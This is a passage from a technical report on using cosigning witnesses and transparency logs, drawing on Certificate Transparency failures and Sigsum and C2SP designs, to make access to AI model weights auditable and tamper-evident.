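*Server Monitoring*, McMillion's slides for an IETF meeting, describes the same problem for web certificates. A browser trusts a certificate because cosigners have signed the log. The website's owner would use a separate index to find certificates issued for the site, and that index would have cosigners too. If the two sets of cosigners differ, an attacker can target the weaker one. McMillion proposes recording the index's root hashes as entries in the certificate log, so that whichever cosigners the browser trusts also cover the index.

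A developer could do the same with the summaries it gives to directors. If it adds the hash of each monthly summary to the weight-access log, the cosignatures on the log also commit the developer to one version of the summary. A director who requires an inclusion proof for the summary can then be sure that the auditor's log contains the hash of the same document.

The operator may also try to weaken a policy after readers have adopted it. haydentherapper worried that a log's operator could silently switch to a single witness under its own control, and proposed putting the witness policy in Sigstore's trusted root file, which changes only publicly and with the approval of several keyholders. A reviewer replied that clients should control their own policies. For the weight-access log, the reviewer's position is safer, provided that the readers agree on a policy together and the developer doesn't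 administer the computers that store it. Sigsum says that in its tools, a policy file installed on a computer overrides a built-in policy of the same name. An administrator with access to the auditor's laptop could therefore replace "4 of 5" with "1 of 5" without changing the policy name the auditor sees. Readers who compare tree heads should also compare the hashes of their policy files at the same time.

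### When old heads keep getting new timestamps

The auditor rejects cosignatures more than a day old to guard against a frozen view, but this check fails if his quorum is too small. Suppose he requires cosignatures from 3 of 5 witnesses, A through E, and E colludes with the operator. The operator sends the head of size 1,001 to A, B and E, and the storage system releases the weights. The operator never sends that head to C and D, so they honestly renew their cosignatures on size 1,000 every day. E also renews its cosignature on size 1,000, despite having cosigned size 1,001, so the operator can show the auditor three fresh cosignatures on the old head.

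The auditor sees three fresh signatures on a log that seems not to have grown. Comparing heads will not show a fork, because the shorter log is a prefix of the longer one. The only proof of misconduct is a pair of signatures from E, which signed 1,001 as the largest tree size it had seen and later signed 1,000 as the largest. If the storage system and the auditor both require 4 of 5 signatures, the operator cannot roll back the log even with two colluders, for the same reason that it cannot split the log. If only the auditor requires 4, the operator can roll back the log with two colluders but not with one.

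In a 2021 discussion of Sigsum's design, recorded in Sigsum's notes, Hutchinson and Dahlberg disagreed about whether witnesses should deal with old heads at all. Hutchinson argued that witnessing was meant to prevent split views and that monitors should look for newer heads from as many sources as possible. Dahlberg answered that witnessing should let a monitor find everything that other readers accept, and that searching many sources is a heavy burden and easy to misconfigure. Dahlberg's position suits a private log better, because its auditor has hardly any other sources.

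Hutchinson also suggested giving witnesses separate keys for separate claims, so that a reader could set separate signature thresholds for consistency and freshness. Dahlberg conceded that freshness is hard to police. If someone signs a document two weeks late under the date already printed on it, nobody can later prove that they broke a rule against signing old documents. In notes from the following month, Sigsum (2021) limited the basic format to the append-only check and warned monitors to make sure their views were fresh.

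The C2SP protocol now requires a timestamp in every cosignature, but as of April 2026 its text still has only a placeholder for the monitors' method.

Another answer, from designers of web certificates, is to require cosigners that also keep a copy of the entries. According to a post in the discussion *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, each such mirror would be locked to one view and would serve its entries to monitors, so monitors could see any view that reached a quorum of mirrors. In its test programme for these certificates, Chrome requires cosignatures from mirrors. A developer is unlikely to give several outsiders copies of its access records, but it could allow each witness to tell the auditor, on request, the largest head that witness has cosigned for the log.

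### When a witness loses its record

A witness stores each head before it replies, which protects against a crash but not against a failed disk or a restored backup. After such a loss, the witness treats the log as new, with a recorded size of zero, and accepts the next head without proof. Google says it may reset its development witnesses at any time without notice, but will not reset its staging witnesses without a good reason.

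An honest operator will notice that the witness has lost its record, because when the operator states the old size as 1,000, the witness refuses the request and reports a size of zero. Readers won't notice, because the next cosignature looks the same as the earlier ones. Möller concludes that a reader who sees a single cosignature must assume it is the witness's first. A reader needs two cosignatures from the same witness to learn anything about the log, namely that everything in the smaller tree is still in the larger one.

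A witness that has lost its record can, like a colluder, sign a history that conflicts with its earlier signatures, but only once, because the new history then binds it. The operator could use this to roll back the log. Suppose the quorum is 4 of 5, and A, B, C and D signed the true head of size 1,001 while the operator withheld it from E. If a fault at a shared host then erases the records of B, C and D, the operator can get those three and E to sign a false head of the same size. An auditor who arrives afterwards has no earlier head that conflicts with it. If the host restores the records from last Sunday's backup, the operator can rewrite only the entries added since Sunday.

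A witness that has lost its memory of past heads can often recover by asking the readers, not the operator, for the newest head that carries its own signature. If it cannot be sure it has the newest one, it should retire its key, tell the readers and return under a new key. Otherwise, the old key would suggest to readers that the witness's memory is unbroken.

### Replacing witnesses over the years

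An access log may have to outlast some of its witnesses. While witnesses are being replaced, some readers will have the new policy and others the old one, and the operator can use this to show the two groups different logs. If r of the n witnesses are new, the outgoing witnesses can sign for readers with the old policy and the incoming ones for readers with the new policy. The safe condition becomes 2k > n + r + f, so each replacement weakens the panel as much as one more colluder would.

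Replacing witnesses weakens a 4-of-5 quorum while some readers still have the old policy. If one witness is replaced, readers are protected against one colluding witness. If two are replaced, they are protected only if every witness is honest. If three are replaced at once, an operator can show old and new readers different trees without any dishonest witness. Readers should therefore replace one witness at a time and wait until every reader has the new policy before replacing another. A new witness has no record of the log, so before it signs anything it should receive a head that the old quorum has cosigned. Otherwise the operator could start it on a false tree.

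*Handle historical Sigsum policies* (mchack-work), by a developer of software for checking a small security device called the TKey, describes how old proofs can fail after a witness shuts down. If the device's maker removes the witness from its policy, verification fails for a customer who later buys a device with an older proof. The maker can keep the witness in the policy, or store past policies and choose one by the date of the proof. Rudberg says that Sigsum never changes a policy after releasing it and gives each new version a new name, so a proof that passed under a named policy continues to pass under it.

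The weight-access log mostly avoids this problem because its operator can make new proofs. In 2032, an auditor who wants to check entry 1,001 can ask for an inclusion proof against the latest head, which the current witnesses have cosigned. He needs the old cosignatures only if the log has closed or if he wants to establish what the developer showed somebody in 2026.

Readers should therefore keep every past policy, with its dates and the public keys of retired witnesses, as Sigstore's contributors concluded. But a thief who collects enough old signing keys can sign a false head and backdate it. Sigstore's proposal for closed logs includes publishing the log's final head, so that readers can reject any proof inconsistent with it. Readers of a running log can do the same whenever the witnesses change, by saving a head signed by both the outgoing and incoming panels and rejecting any older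 head inconsistent with it.

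## What has experience with public logs shown?

Public logs have failed often, and every known cause was a fault, a mistake or a break-in. Certificate Transparency has the longest record. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer counted 23 failures of certificate logs from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Ayer runs Cert Spotter, which monitors these logs, and was the first to report some of the failures.

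The first three columns below give Ayer's count. The last column applies the C2SP rules to each kind of failure, assuming the witness receives tree heads and proofs but no entries.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal | Would a witness have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log never added a certificate it had issued a receipt for | 6 | 6 | No |
| The log added certificates after its deadline | 5 | 0 | No |
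| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 | No |
| The operator signed inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 | Yes, if readers refuse uncosigned heads |
| The operator lost data | 1 | 1 | No |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 | No |
| Somebody may have stolen the signing key | 1 | 1 | It would stop false tree heads but not false receipts |

Witnesses could therefore have prevented four of the 23 failures and limited the damage from one more. Addressing the other 18 would have required better log software or readers who check the entries.

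### Why logs break

Many certificate logs issue a receipt immediately and add the certificate to the tree later, in a batch. Ayer blames this practice for six failures and suspects it in four more whose cause is unknown. If certificates arrive faster than the log can process them, it misses the deadline for adding them. If the server loses its queue, the log can no longer add certificates for which it has already issued receipts. Ayer recommends that a log issue a receipt only after it has signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry. An overloaded log then makes its customers wait longer, and a crash doesn't leave receipts for certificates missing from the tree.

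Six further failures came from storing the log in an ordinary database. A log only adds records, so it doesn't need a database's ability to change and delete them, and a database adds ways to fail and makes recovery slower. In October 2022, for example, Chrome retired two of the logs run by the certificate authority DigiCert after database failures that DeBlasio (2022) called unrecoverable in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*. Ayer would instead keep the log in numbered files that are never changed once written.

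Configuration mistakes are rarer but can produce a split view directly. In 2016 an operator reused a log's signing key for a test log, so the same key signed two unrelated histories. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to the database that its production servers used to coordinate, which led to inconsistent heads on two logs. Sunlight, a newer program for running certificate logs, has a lock that detects a reused key and stops two servers from writing to one log. The lock guards against mistakes, but the operator controls it, so it doesn't protect readers from a dishonest operator.

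Ayer estimates that these changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A developer building a weight-access log could adopt all of them. The rule about receipts matters most, because the developer's storage system would release the weights based on a receipt. However, newer software also has bugs. IPng Networks, which runs several certificate logs, retired one in September 2025 after a bug put incorrect data into its tree at two positions.

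### Two minutes of a false history

The clearest example of an accidental split view is a log run by the security company Venafi. On 28 February 2017, Amazon's cloud storage service, where the log kept its backups, went down. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported the result to Chrome's policy mailing list, and Steve Topletz of Venafi supplied the timeline, in GMT:

1. At 17:36 the log made its last successful backup. It went on accepting certificates.
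2. At 18:42 it published a tree head of size 90,167.
3. At 18:55 Amazon's automatic scaling system shut down the server.
4. At 22:22 a replacement server loaded the old backup and signed a tree head of size 90,161, which went public a minute later.
5. At 22:25 Venafi noticed and stopped the server.
6. At 22:32 the log was back with its correct tree of 90,167 entries.

The replacement server had added waiting certificates in a different order. The two trees agree up to position 90,156. After that, the bad tree held four certificates that appear at later positions in the good one and lacked six others altogether, so no valid consistency proof could connect the two heads. Ayer asked for a proof, received an invalid one, and noticed that the log now returned a different certificate at position 90,160.

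Nine monitors received the bad head in the two minutes it was public. Google's two monitors missed it because they happened to check before or after that interval. If the other nine had also missed it, nobody outside Venafi might have known.

Two weeks later the log failed again. A new server looked for a backup file that another server had not finished uploading, found nothing, and started with an empty database. It then signed a head of size zero for a log that had held 91,945 entries that afternoon. Venafi removed the server after about two minutes and roughly 100 requests for the head.

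A witness would have refused both heads, provided it had cosigned the log's previous one. In the February incident, it would have had 13 minutes to cosign the correct head between its publication and the shutdown. It would then have refused to cosign the replacement server's smaller tree, and would have accepted the correct tree as unchanged once Venafi restored it. If the log's software had waited for a cosignature before publishing, the mistake would have added ten minutes of downtime and the log could have kept operating.

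### A key that somebody may have stolen

DigiCert's failure began when an attacker reached the machines behind its second log, CT2, as Rowley (2020) announced on 3 May 2020 in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. The company managed these servers with Salt, a program that sends instructions to many machines at once. Newly published flaws in Salt let anyone who could connect to its central server issue instructions without logging in, and DigiCert's central server was open to the internet. Its hosting provider had offered no private network when DigiCert built the log.

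The attacker ran other services on the machines, which made the intrusion obvious. An intruder who had not done so might have gone unnoticed for longer. The attacker did not seem to realise that they could reach the signing key. Rowley thought it unlikely that the key had been taken, but had no proof either way and concluded that it was safer to assume it was stolen. DigiCert stopped the log from accepting new certificates the same day.

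Rowley first put the compromise at 7 pm on 2 May. After examining the company's records, he advised browsers to distrust everything after 5 pm, the time of the last tree head he considered good. DigiCert (2020) repeated that cut-off in a public statement and said it did not believe anybody had misused the key. Everyone else had to rely on DigiCert's own records to date the compromise. Timestamped cosignatures from witnesses would have given outsiders an independent record of what the log contained before the break-in.

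Cosignatures would not have helped with the receipts. A thief with the log's key can sign a receipt for a certificate that no tree contains, and a browser that checks only the signature will accept it. This is another reason the weight-access log's storage system should require an inclusion proof against a cosigned head.

### One wrong bit

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alert about Yeti 2022, another DigiCert log, because the root hash it calculated from the log's first 65,569,149 entries differed from the one the log had signed. Google's team and another user of the Cert Spotter software saw the same problem. Ayer describes the incident in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021).

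Andrew Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. DigiCert reported that one bit of the hash had changed before it signed the tree head, so Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn until one version fitted. He gave both values in his message to the mailing list, and they differ only in the first byte. It should have been b7 in hexadecimal, but the tree had b6. The most likely explanation is a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

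The error was permanent. DigiCert could not alter the entry to match the wrong hash, because nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash. It could not correct the hash either, because it had already signed a root computed from that hash. Another log, Nimbus 2018, had survived a mismatch because its tree was right and its operator could correct the wrong entries it returned.

A witness would probably have cosigned every head of Yeti 2022, because each new tree extended the previous one, including the wrong hash. Witnesses don't see the entries, so they couldn't have detected that the hash didn't match its entry. Detecting this kind of error requires someone to hold the entries and recalculate the root. Anyone can volunteer to do this on the public web, but the readers of a weight-access log would have to arrange for one of themselves to do it.

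### An alarm that nobody heard

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched a family of logs called Raio in July 2025, which publish the tree as many small files called tiles. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, explained how one of these logs lost some of its tiles. A week before the launch, an engineer had changed how the log's software recovered from a failed write. If a write failed and reloading the log also failed, the software ignored the second error and continued without the missing tiles.

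Both errors occurred at 10:24 UTC on 30 July, about 18 hours after Cloudflare had applied for browsers to accept the log. Cloudflare's monitor failed to fetch the tiles 47 minutes later and recorded the error, but sent no alert. The company learned of the fault the next day from Google, whose team credited Ayer with the discovery. Cloudflare withdrew its applications within 35 minutes of the report. No browser yet relied on the log, and Cloudflare replaced it in early August.

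On 20 August, Ayer reported a second fault, which affected all the Raio logs. Each entry came with a list of certificates connecting it to a trusted authority, and some lists were incomplete. The tree's hashes do not cover these lists, so Cloudflare could rewrite the old files. Chrome's team agreed to the repair, and Cloudflare finished it in early September. Cloudflare had announced the change, but an operator could alter unhashed data in secret without affecting any proof. In a weight-access log, the hash of each entry should therefore cover everything a reader relies on, including the name of the person behind an account.

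The Raio logs still had intermittent availability problems in March 2026. Valenta wrote in a reply to Vasily (2026), in *Static CT Logs*, that Chrome had temporarily moved them to its "rejected" state to stop them from flooding its engineers with alerts.

### Has anyone split a public log on purpose?

Ayer attributes none of the 23 failures to a deliberate split view. Where the slides explain inconsistent heads, the causes were a reused key, a wrongly connected test server and Venafi's botched recovery. The causes of four failures of other or unstated kinds are unknown, but Ayer thinks they probably resulted from asynchronous merging, which means adding certificates to the tree after issuing their receipts.

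This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Every failure on the list was discovered because monitors noticed a problem or the operator admitted it. A careful attacker would show the false tree to only one victim, and Chrome's audits of receipts would be unlikely to protect that victim.

Venafi's case shows that an out-of-date backup and an automatic restart can cause a split view without anyone intending it. Most companies have both, so the developer's readers are more likely to meet an accidental fork than a malicious one. They need a way to respond that doesn't depend on guessing the motive.

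### Why Chrome treats accidents like attacks

People on Chrome's mailing list disagreed about what to do with Venafi's log. Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the Certificate Transparency specifications and worked at Google, wanted to keep it. Every certificate in the bad tree was also in the good one, so in his view the log had served the system's purpose even though it had broken the letter of its rules. He added that no log can be perfectly reliable and that removing one is very hard on its operator. He thought an operator that had explained and fixed a harmless mistake should be allowed to continue, and that monitors could ignore the one bad head.

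Ayer replied that monitors could not easily do so. Those that had accepted the bad head could no longer verify anything the log added, which by then was more than 1,000 certificates. Monitors that skipped the verification had missed four entries without realising it. To recover, a monitor would have to return to a head from before the fork. The version of Cert Spotter that people install on their own machines stored no old heads, so it would have to read the whole log again. Browsers and monitors would also need a way to tell one another which signed heads to ignore.

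Ayer's other objection was that the operator of a malicious log could show Google a complete tree and show monitors one without the fraudulent certificates. If caught, the operator could blame the second tree on a technical problem. Venafi's actions were therefore "indistinguishable from those of a malicious log", although Ayer did not accuse the company of malice.

Ryan Sleevi of Chrome also worried that a log might issue a receipt between the two heads and never honour it. Laurie answered that any log can do this at any time, and Venafi said it had issued no receipts during the incident. Laurie was right about that, but his point doesn't answer Ayer's objection. If a plausible explanation is enough to excuse conflicting heads, a dishonest operator only needs to prepare one in advance. Chrome chose to err on the side of caution, as Sleevi put it, and Ayer counted the log among the fatal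 failures.

When Chrome retired DigiCert's CT2 log, O'Brien (2020) wrote in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome cannot tell accidental from intentional misbehaviour, so it responds to nearly every kind of log incident as if it were intentional. Chrome treated Yeti 2022 the same way, although O'Brien (2021) stressed in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that there was no evidence of any fault by DigiCert.

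The policy is bearable because no certificate depends on a single log. According to agwa.name, the Chrome and Apple rules in 2021 required two things:

- at least one receipt from a log that the browser approves of at the time of the visit
- between two and five receipts, depending on the certificate's lifetime, from logs that it approved of when they issued the receipts.

A retired log no longer counts towards the first requirement but still counts towards the second for certificates issued before its retirement. Existing certificates therefore keep working as long as one of their other logs is still in good standing. Seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022, and none of the failures affected people browsing the web.

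Chrome accepted receipts from CT2 dated up to 4 May 2020, about a day after the suspected theft. When a member of the mailing list asked why, O'Brien replied that an earlier date would have broken certificates without protecting anybody, because Chrome also required every certificate to have a receipt from another log it still trusted. Removing CT2 completely would have made millions of certificates fail.

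Logs have survived some faults, including all five missed deadlines in Ayer's count. Ayer favoured judging downtime case by case, because an operator can repair it, whereas a signed tree head is permanent. *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced new guidance on how Chrome judges the severity of an incident and what it expects operators to do. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires logs to be append-only and consistent "from every point of view", and lets the Chrome team remove any log at any time, for any reason.

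Google has staff who enforce these rules. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program called Monologue that checks logs almost continuously for availability, missing certificates and inconsistent trees. Security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. The engineer in charge first checks whether the monitoring is at fault, then may contact the operator and discuss the case on the public mailing list.

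A developer with a single weight-access log cannot retire it so easily, and the log's readers need to decide in advance how to handle a mismatch.

### Witnesses already at work

Public witnessing began with logs that serve software and firmware. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes OmniWitness, a program by Google's TrustFabric team that volunteers ran to check and cosign the heads of several logs. Its list covered six projects:

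- the Go checksum database, which records the hash of each published version of a Go package
- Sigsum
- Sigstore
- Android Binary Transparency, for Google's phone software
- LVFS, which distributes firmware updates to Linux computers
- the log for the firmware of ArmoredWitness, the team's own witness device.

The volunteers found it hard to keep their copies of the program up to date because each had to install an update whenever a new log joined or the program changed. It was also unclear which version each volunteer was running. In response, the team developed ArmoredWitness, a small, dedicated computer with open hardware and software that a custodian plugs in and leaves running. It checks every stage of its own software as it starts. A public log records each firmware release, so anybody can rebuild a release from the source code and compare the result.

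Fifteen custodians hold these devices, according to Transparency.dev. Spreading them out makes it harder to seize or coerce the whole network. Transparency.dev still counts all 15 as one "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates them. Under the counting rule, they are closer to one witness than to 15, since a bad firmware release could reach them all. The firmware log would provide evidence of the release, but perhaps only after the devices had signed conflicting heads.

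Transparency.dev also recommends an odd number of witnesses, although an even number is safer if readers require only a bare majority.

The shared Witness Network, which publishes the lists of logs that witnesses serve, aims to add independent operators. The witnesses that three organisations document are still for testing or staging:

| Operator | Witnesses running | Plans for a production witness |
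|---|---|---|
| Google | One for development, one for staging | In preparation as of April 2026 |
| IPng Networks | One for testing, one for staging | Under construction, with no launch date |
| Geomys | One for staging | None described for this witness |

IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports load tests of the company's staging witness at 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs. That is ample capacity for a weight-access log that publishes a head every hour, which would send the witness 24 requests a day. IPng Networks promises support until December 2029 and will replace its keys every year, so readers would have to update their policies every year too.

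Reliability is less certain, because all three organisations run these witnesses on a best-effort basis or without staff on call. Geomys runs its witness in the same program as its staging certificate logs, and warns that the witness may well encounter bugs because it tests new versions of Sunlight. The witness's keys are software keys on an encrypted disk that staff must unlock by hand when the machine starts. With only three operators, a developer would have to require all three signatures to withstand one dishonest witness, and a single witness failure left unattended over a weekend could then stop the developer's log.

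In 2024, Sigsum's site listed two test logs and two test witnesses. By 2026, Sigsum had a production policy with two logs and three witnesses, though all three witnesses belong to one corporate group. Sigsum's tools enforce the policy when they verify a proof, so a proof with too few cosignatures fails.

### When cosignatures are optional

A cosignature protects only users whose software requires it, so a log can have many witnesses and still leave its users exposed. In the Go checksum database, Google records the name, version and hash of every package version that its download service encounters. Valsorda notes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that the `go get` command verifies an inclusion proof for each package it downloads, which protects all Go users without requiring package authors to manage keys. Services such as gopherwatch and Source Spotter read the log and notify authors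 when a new version of their package appears.

That check alone would not expose a split view. OmniWitness's cosignatures on the database protect a user only if that user's tools require them. When Sigstore contributors proposed the two-level quorum, they were still debating how users' software should learn which witnesses to require.

Valsorda built a small server to show how little work a transparent log now takes. The server lets people look up one another's public encryption keys by email address. The log and its proofs required about 250 lines of code, and the whole project added fewer than 500. People can search the log for keys that the server has published under their addresses without their permission.

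After publishing the tutorial, Valsorda added a correction. The monitoring tool had not checked whether the log's head was recent, so the server could have hidden new entries by serving an old head. The fix, about 15 lines of code, checks the timestamps on witnesses' cosignatures. Valsorda is an expert designer and overlooked this frozen view while writing a tutorial on the subject, so a developer's own engineers could easily overlook it too.

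The server also stores each user's key in its database before it adds the key's hash to the log. If the server lost a key after logging its hash, Valsorda points out, monitors could not tell whether the key was really lost or the operator was refusing to reveal a malicious one. Chrome faces the same problem with failed logs, and the remedy is to ensure that an honest operator never ends up in that position.

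Large messaging services log their users' keys with a related design called key transparency, which Apple, WhatsApp and Signal have all deployed, according to Valsorda. It is considerably more complex than a simple log, but it offers better privacy and, in some settings, scales more easily. A weight-access log has far fewer readers and entries than these services have users, so it could use the simpler design.

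### Making witnesses part of the certificate

Merkle Tree Certificates, a draft IETF standard, would build the log into web certificates. Certificates now carry receipts from logs, but under the draft they would instead rely on the log itself and its cosigners, and the browser would decide which cosigners to trust. Valsorda describes the proposal as a redesign that would bring web certificates into line with newer logs, whose users check inclusion proofs and are better protected against split views.

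This would remove the most common fatal failure in Ayer's count, in which a log issues a receipt and then never adds the certificate, because a certificate that needs proof of inclusion can't exist until the log has added it. A head that contradicts an earlier one, such as Venafi's, would not get cosignatures from honest witnesses, so the authority could not use it to issue certificates.

Ordinary cosigners would still miss an error like the flipped bit in Yeti 2022. The mirrors that Chrome requires in its test programme could find such an error in time for the operator to correct it if they recalculated the root from their copies of the entries before signing.

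A drawback of Merkle Tree Certificates is that certificate authorities would depend on their cosigners every time they issue certificates. A log that loses its quorum today may inconvenience people who verify software, but a certificate authority that lost its quorum would have to stop issuing until enough cosigners returned. As of 2026, Merkle Tree Certificates are still a draft standard under test, and it is not yet known how reliable a panel of independent cosigners can be at the scale of the web.

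## How would witnessing work for a log that outsiders may not read?

A witness can protect a log without reading its entries. It needs only the log's name, size and root hash, the operator's signature and the hashes of a consistency proof, so the entries can all stay inside the company.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a work-in-progress draft submitted to the IETF, describes the closest published design. A company keeps a private log on its own machines and sends only signed tree heads to outside witnesses. Mih wrote it for any stream of signed records, such as lists of software components or records of what AI agents did. It doesn't cover model weights, so a developer would have to adapt it.

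The adaptation described here is new and untested. It combines the log rules from Mih, the messages from the C2SP witness protocol and the gate from research on accountable decryption. Its schedules, filler entries, emergency rules and deadlines are suggestions.

### What leaves the building

Each access to the weights goes through these steps:

1. The storage system sends the log a record of the request: who or what made it, which model, what action, where any copy will go and who approved it.
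2. The log appends the record immediately.
3. Every hour, the operator signs a tree head, collects cosignatures from five witnesses and gives the cosigned head to every reader.

Mih recommends appending immediately because a company that assembles its log at the end of a period can leave records out, and no later check will detect it. The approval in step 1 follows *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which recommends linking technical records to the approvals and waivers behind them. In many companies, that information is scattered across emails, configuration files and tracking tools.

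The operator would keep the entries private but send witnesses some of their hashes. In the earlier example, the consistency proof from size 1,000 to size 1,001 included the hash of entry 1,001 by itself. A witness could guess what the record was, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. With 86,400 seconds in a day, 500 employees and four kinds of action, there are about 173 million possible records for one day, which a laptop could try in minutes. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, a paper on a prototype that signs records of AI policy decisions, warns that hashing does not keep a field confidential if it has few possible values. The operator should therefore add 32 random bytes to each entry before hashing it, and show them only to readers who may see the entry.

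The log's name can also reveal to witnesses when the developer starts work on a model, if it registers a new log for each one. The developer can avoid this by using a single log with a neutral name for all models.

### What size and timing tell a witness

According to Mih, signed heads reveal only the log's size and how often the operator publishes. For a weight-access log, even this could reveal a lot. If a log that normally grows by 100 entries an hour grows by 4,000, the developer may have just loaded a new model onto its servers, which a rival would like to know before the launch. A burst at 3 am on a Sunday suggests a security incident. If the operator signed a head after every access, the witnesses would know when each access happened.

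Publishing heads at fixed times hides when accesses happen. Mih has the company declare a maximum interval between heads, so that any witness can notice a missing one. In Sigsum's 2021 discussion, Hutchinson pointed out that some logs may publish a new head every six hours even if nothing has changed, while a year-old head may be legitimate in a very slow log. A monitor therefore has to know each log's policy. The weight-access log could publish a head every hour, on the hour, even when there has been no access.

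Filler entries hide the number of accesses. Mih allows them but does not define a scheme. The log could grow by exactly 1,000 entries an hour, so in an hour with 140 real accesses, the software would add 860 fillers. Each filler would contain its own random bytes, so its hash would look like any other, and a label inside would let the auditor's software skip it. The log would then grow by about 8.8 million entries a year, whose hashes would take up 280 MB.

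If an hour brings more than 1,000 accesses, the operator should not hold back the surplus, because somebody could tamper with those records while they wait. The log could instead grow by 10,000 entries in that hour, and the witnesses would learn only that the hour was unusually busy. An insider might also try to record a real access as a filler, so the auditor should compare the number of real entries with the storage system's own count.

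An alternative that uses fewer resources is a log with one entry per hour, containing the root hash of a separate tree of that hour's accesses. Outsiders could then infer only the log's age from its size. An auditor would need two inclusion proofs for each access, one in the hour's tree and one in the main log, and existing tools check only the second.

### A route out of a restricted network

A developer that takes security seriously will keep the log on a restricted network and won't let outsiders connect to it. The C2SP protocol doesn't require them to, because the log's operator contacts the witnesses. A small relay at the edge of the network could handle the traffic:

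1. The log server passes its request to the relay.
2. The relay checks that the request has exactly the expected format, that the operator's signature is valid and that the consistency proof holds.
3. The relay sends the request to the five witnesses' addresses. It can't connect to any others.
4. The relay checks the cosignatures in the replies and passes only valid ones back to the log server.

The relay has no signing key, so an intruder who takes it over can delay or drop messages but can't forge a head or a cosignature. Verifying the proof in step 2 makes it harder to smuggle data out in the proof lines. It also catches an accidental fork, such as one from a restored backup, before the head leaves the company.

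An operator that sends a log head to five witnesses every hour makes 24 × 5 = 120 requests a day. For a log of ten million entries, a consistency proof has at most 25 hashes. The sizes below are calculated from the message format and exclude connection overhead, which adds a few kilobytes per request.

| | Ed25519 signatures | ML-DSA-44 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 1.3 KB | 4.5 KB |
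| One reply | 0.1 KB | 3.3 KB |
| 120 requests and replies | about 175 KB a day | about 930 KB a day |

The weights are far larger. According to a RAND (2024) report on protecting model weights from theft, frontier models need terabytes of storage. A thief with full control of a route limited to 1 MB a day would need about 2,700 years to send out one terabyte. The route could still leak a password or a key, so the relay's checks remain worthwhile.

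### Who refuses a head without enough cosignatures?

When witnesses protect software updates, each user's computer automatically refuses an update that lacks enough cosignatures. A weight-access log has no such users, so the developer and the log's readers have to decide who will refuse a version of the log that lacks enough cosignatures.

One option is for the log's readers to enforce witnessing. The auditor's software rejects any head that lacks a fresh quorum of witness cosignatures, and the auditor won't vouch for the log while it has no valid head. Access to the weights continues in the meantime. This works only if the developer doesn't control the software. A director who sees a green tick on the company's own portal is still relying on the company's word.

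Test installations are another risk, since engineers often replace the real witnesses with a dummy while building a system. Mih defines a label for dummy signatures. Software that recognizes the label treats the head as unwitnessed, and other software rejects the signature. A company that describes its log as witnessed must also name its witnesses, and may not count any that it runs itself.

The other option is a gate that enforces the quorum automatically. The weights stay encrypted, and the gate releases the decryption key only after the request appears in a cosigned tree. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Mark Ryan, 2017) describes a protocol of this kind, in which a trusted hardware device forces anyone who decrypts data to leave evidence that they can't suppress without detection.

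*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) covers a version that splits the decryption key among several trustees instead of relying on a single device. Each trustee uses its share only after verifying that the request is in the log. It also stores the last root hash it saw, as a witness does. Researchers have proposed such systems for search warrants, data shared between organisations and data from vehicles.

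For the weight-access log, the gate would work as follows:

1. A server asks for the weights, and the log appends the request.
2. The operator signs a new head and collects the cosignatures.
3. The gate checks the cosignatures and the inclusion proof for the request.
4. The gate releases the decryption key to that server only.

Checking the log adds very little work. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built an accountable decryption system that takes about 5.5 milliseconds per decryption with 300,000 log entries.

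Commercial software already covers part of step 4. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the security company OPAQUE. A key broker releases the decryption key only after the receiving machine proves that its hardware and software meet conditions set by the model's builder. The article mentions no witnessed log, but the broker could also require a cosigned inclusion proof. The standard is in developer preview. Its public test suite uses synthetic evidence, so passing it shows that the code's logic works but not that the hardware is secure.

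An administrator might also weaken the gate's rules. To guard against this, a weight-access log could hold the gate's software hash and its rules, and the gate could refuse to apply a new rule until it appeared in a cosigned head. Systems that analyse data from users' devices have a similar safeguard. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a design in which a key service gives decryption keys only to programs named in an access policy, and a device will not upload data unless that policy is in a public transparency log. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) applies the idea to training, so that outside auditors can see every program that might process the data.

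### Delay, outages and emergencies

The two ways of enforcing the quorum affect the developer's operations very differently.

| | Readers refuse | A gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to each access | None | Until the next cosigned head |
| Too few witnesses online | Access continues, and readers have no valid head | No server can load the weights |
| Emergency | Access continues | Staff need an emergency route |
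| Time in which someone can alter a new entry | Up to an hour with hourly heads | None after the gate releases the key |

The last row follows from a rule in Mih's draft that entries added since the last witnessed head are no stronger than entries in an unwitnessed log, and that the company must not claim otherwise. With hourly heads, an insider who copies the weights at 10:05 has until 11:00 to rewrite the record. With a gate, the insider gets the key only after the record is in a cosigned tree.

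If a gate relied on hourly heads, a server would wait half an hour on average. With a head every minute, the average wait would be about 30 seconds, plus around a second for the cosignatures. The operator would send the witnesses 7,200 requests a day, or about 56 MB with ML-DSA-44 signatures. A 30-second wait is tolerable for a server that has to load terabytes anyway, since reading one terabyte at 10 gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds. Signing a head for each access request would be faster, but it would reveal to the witnesses when each access happened.

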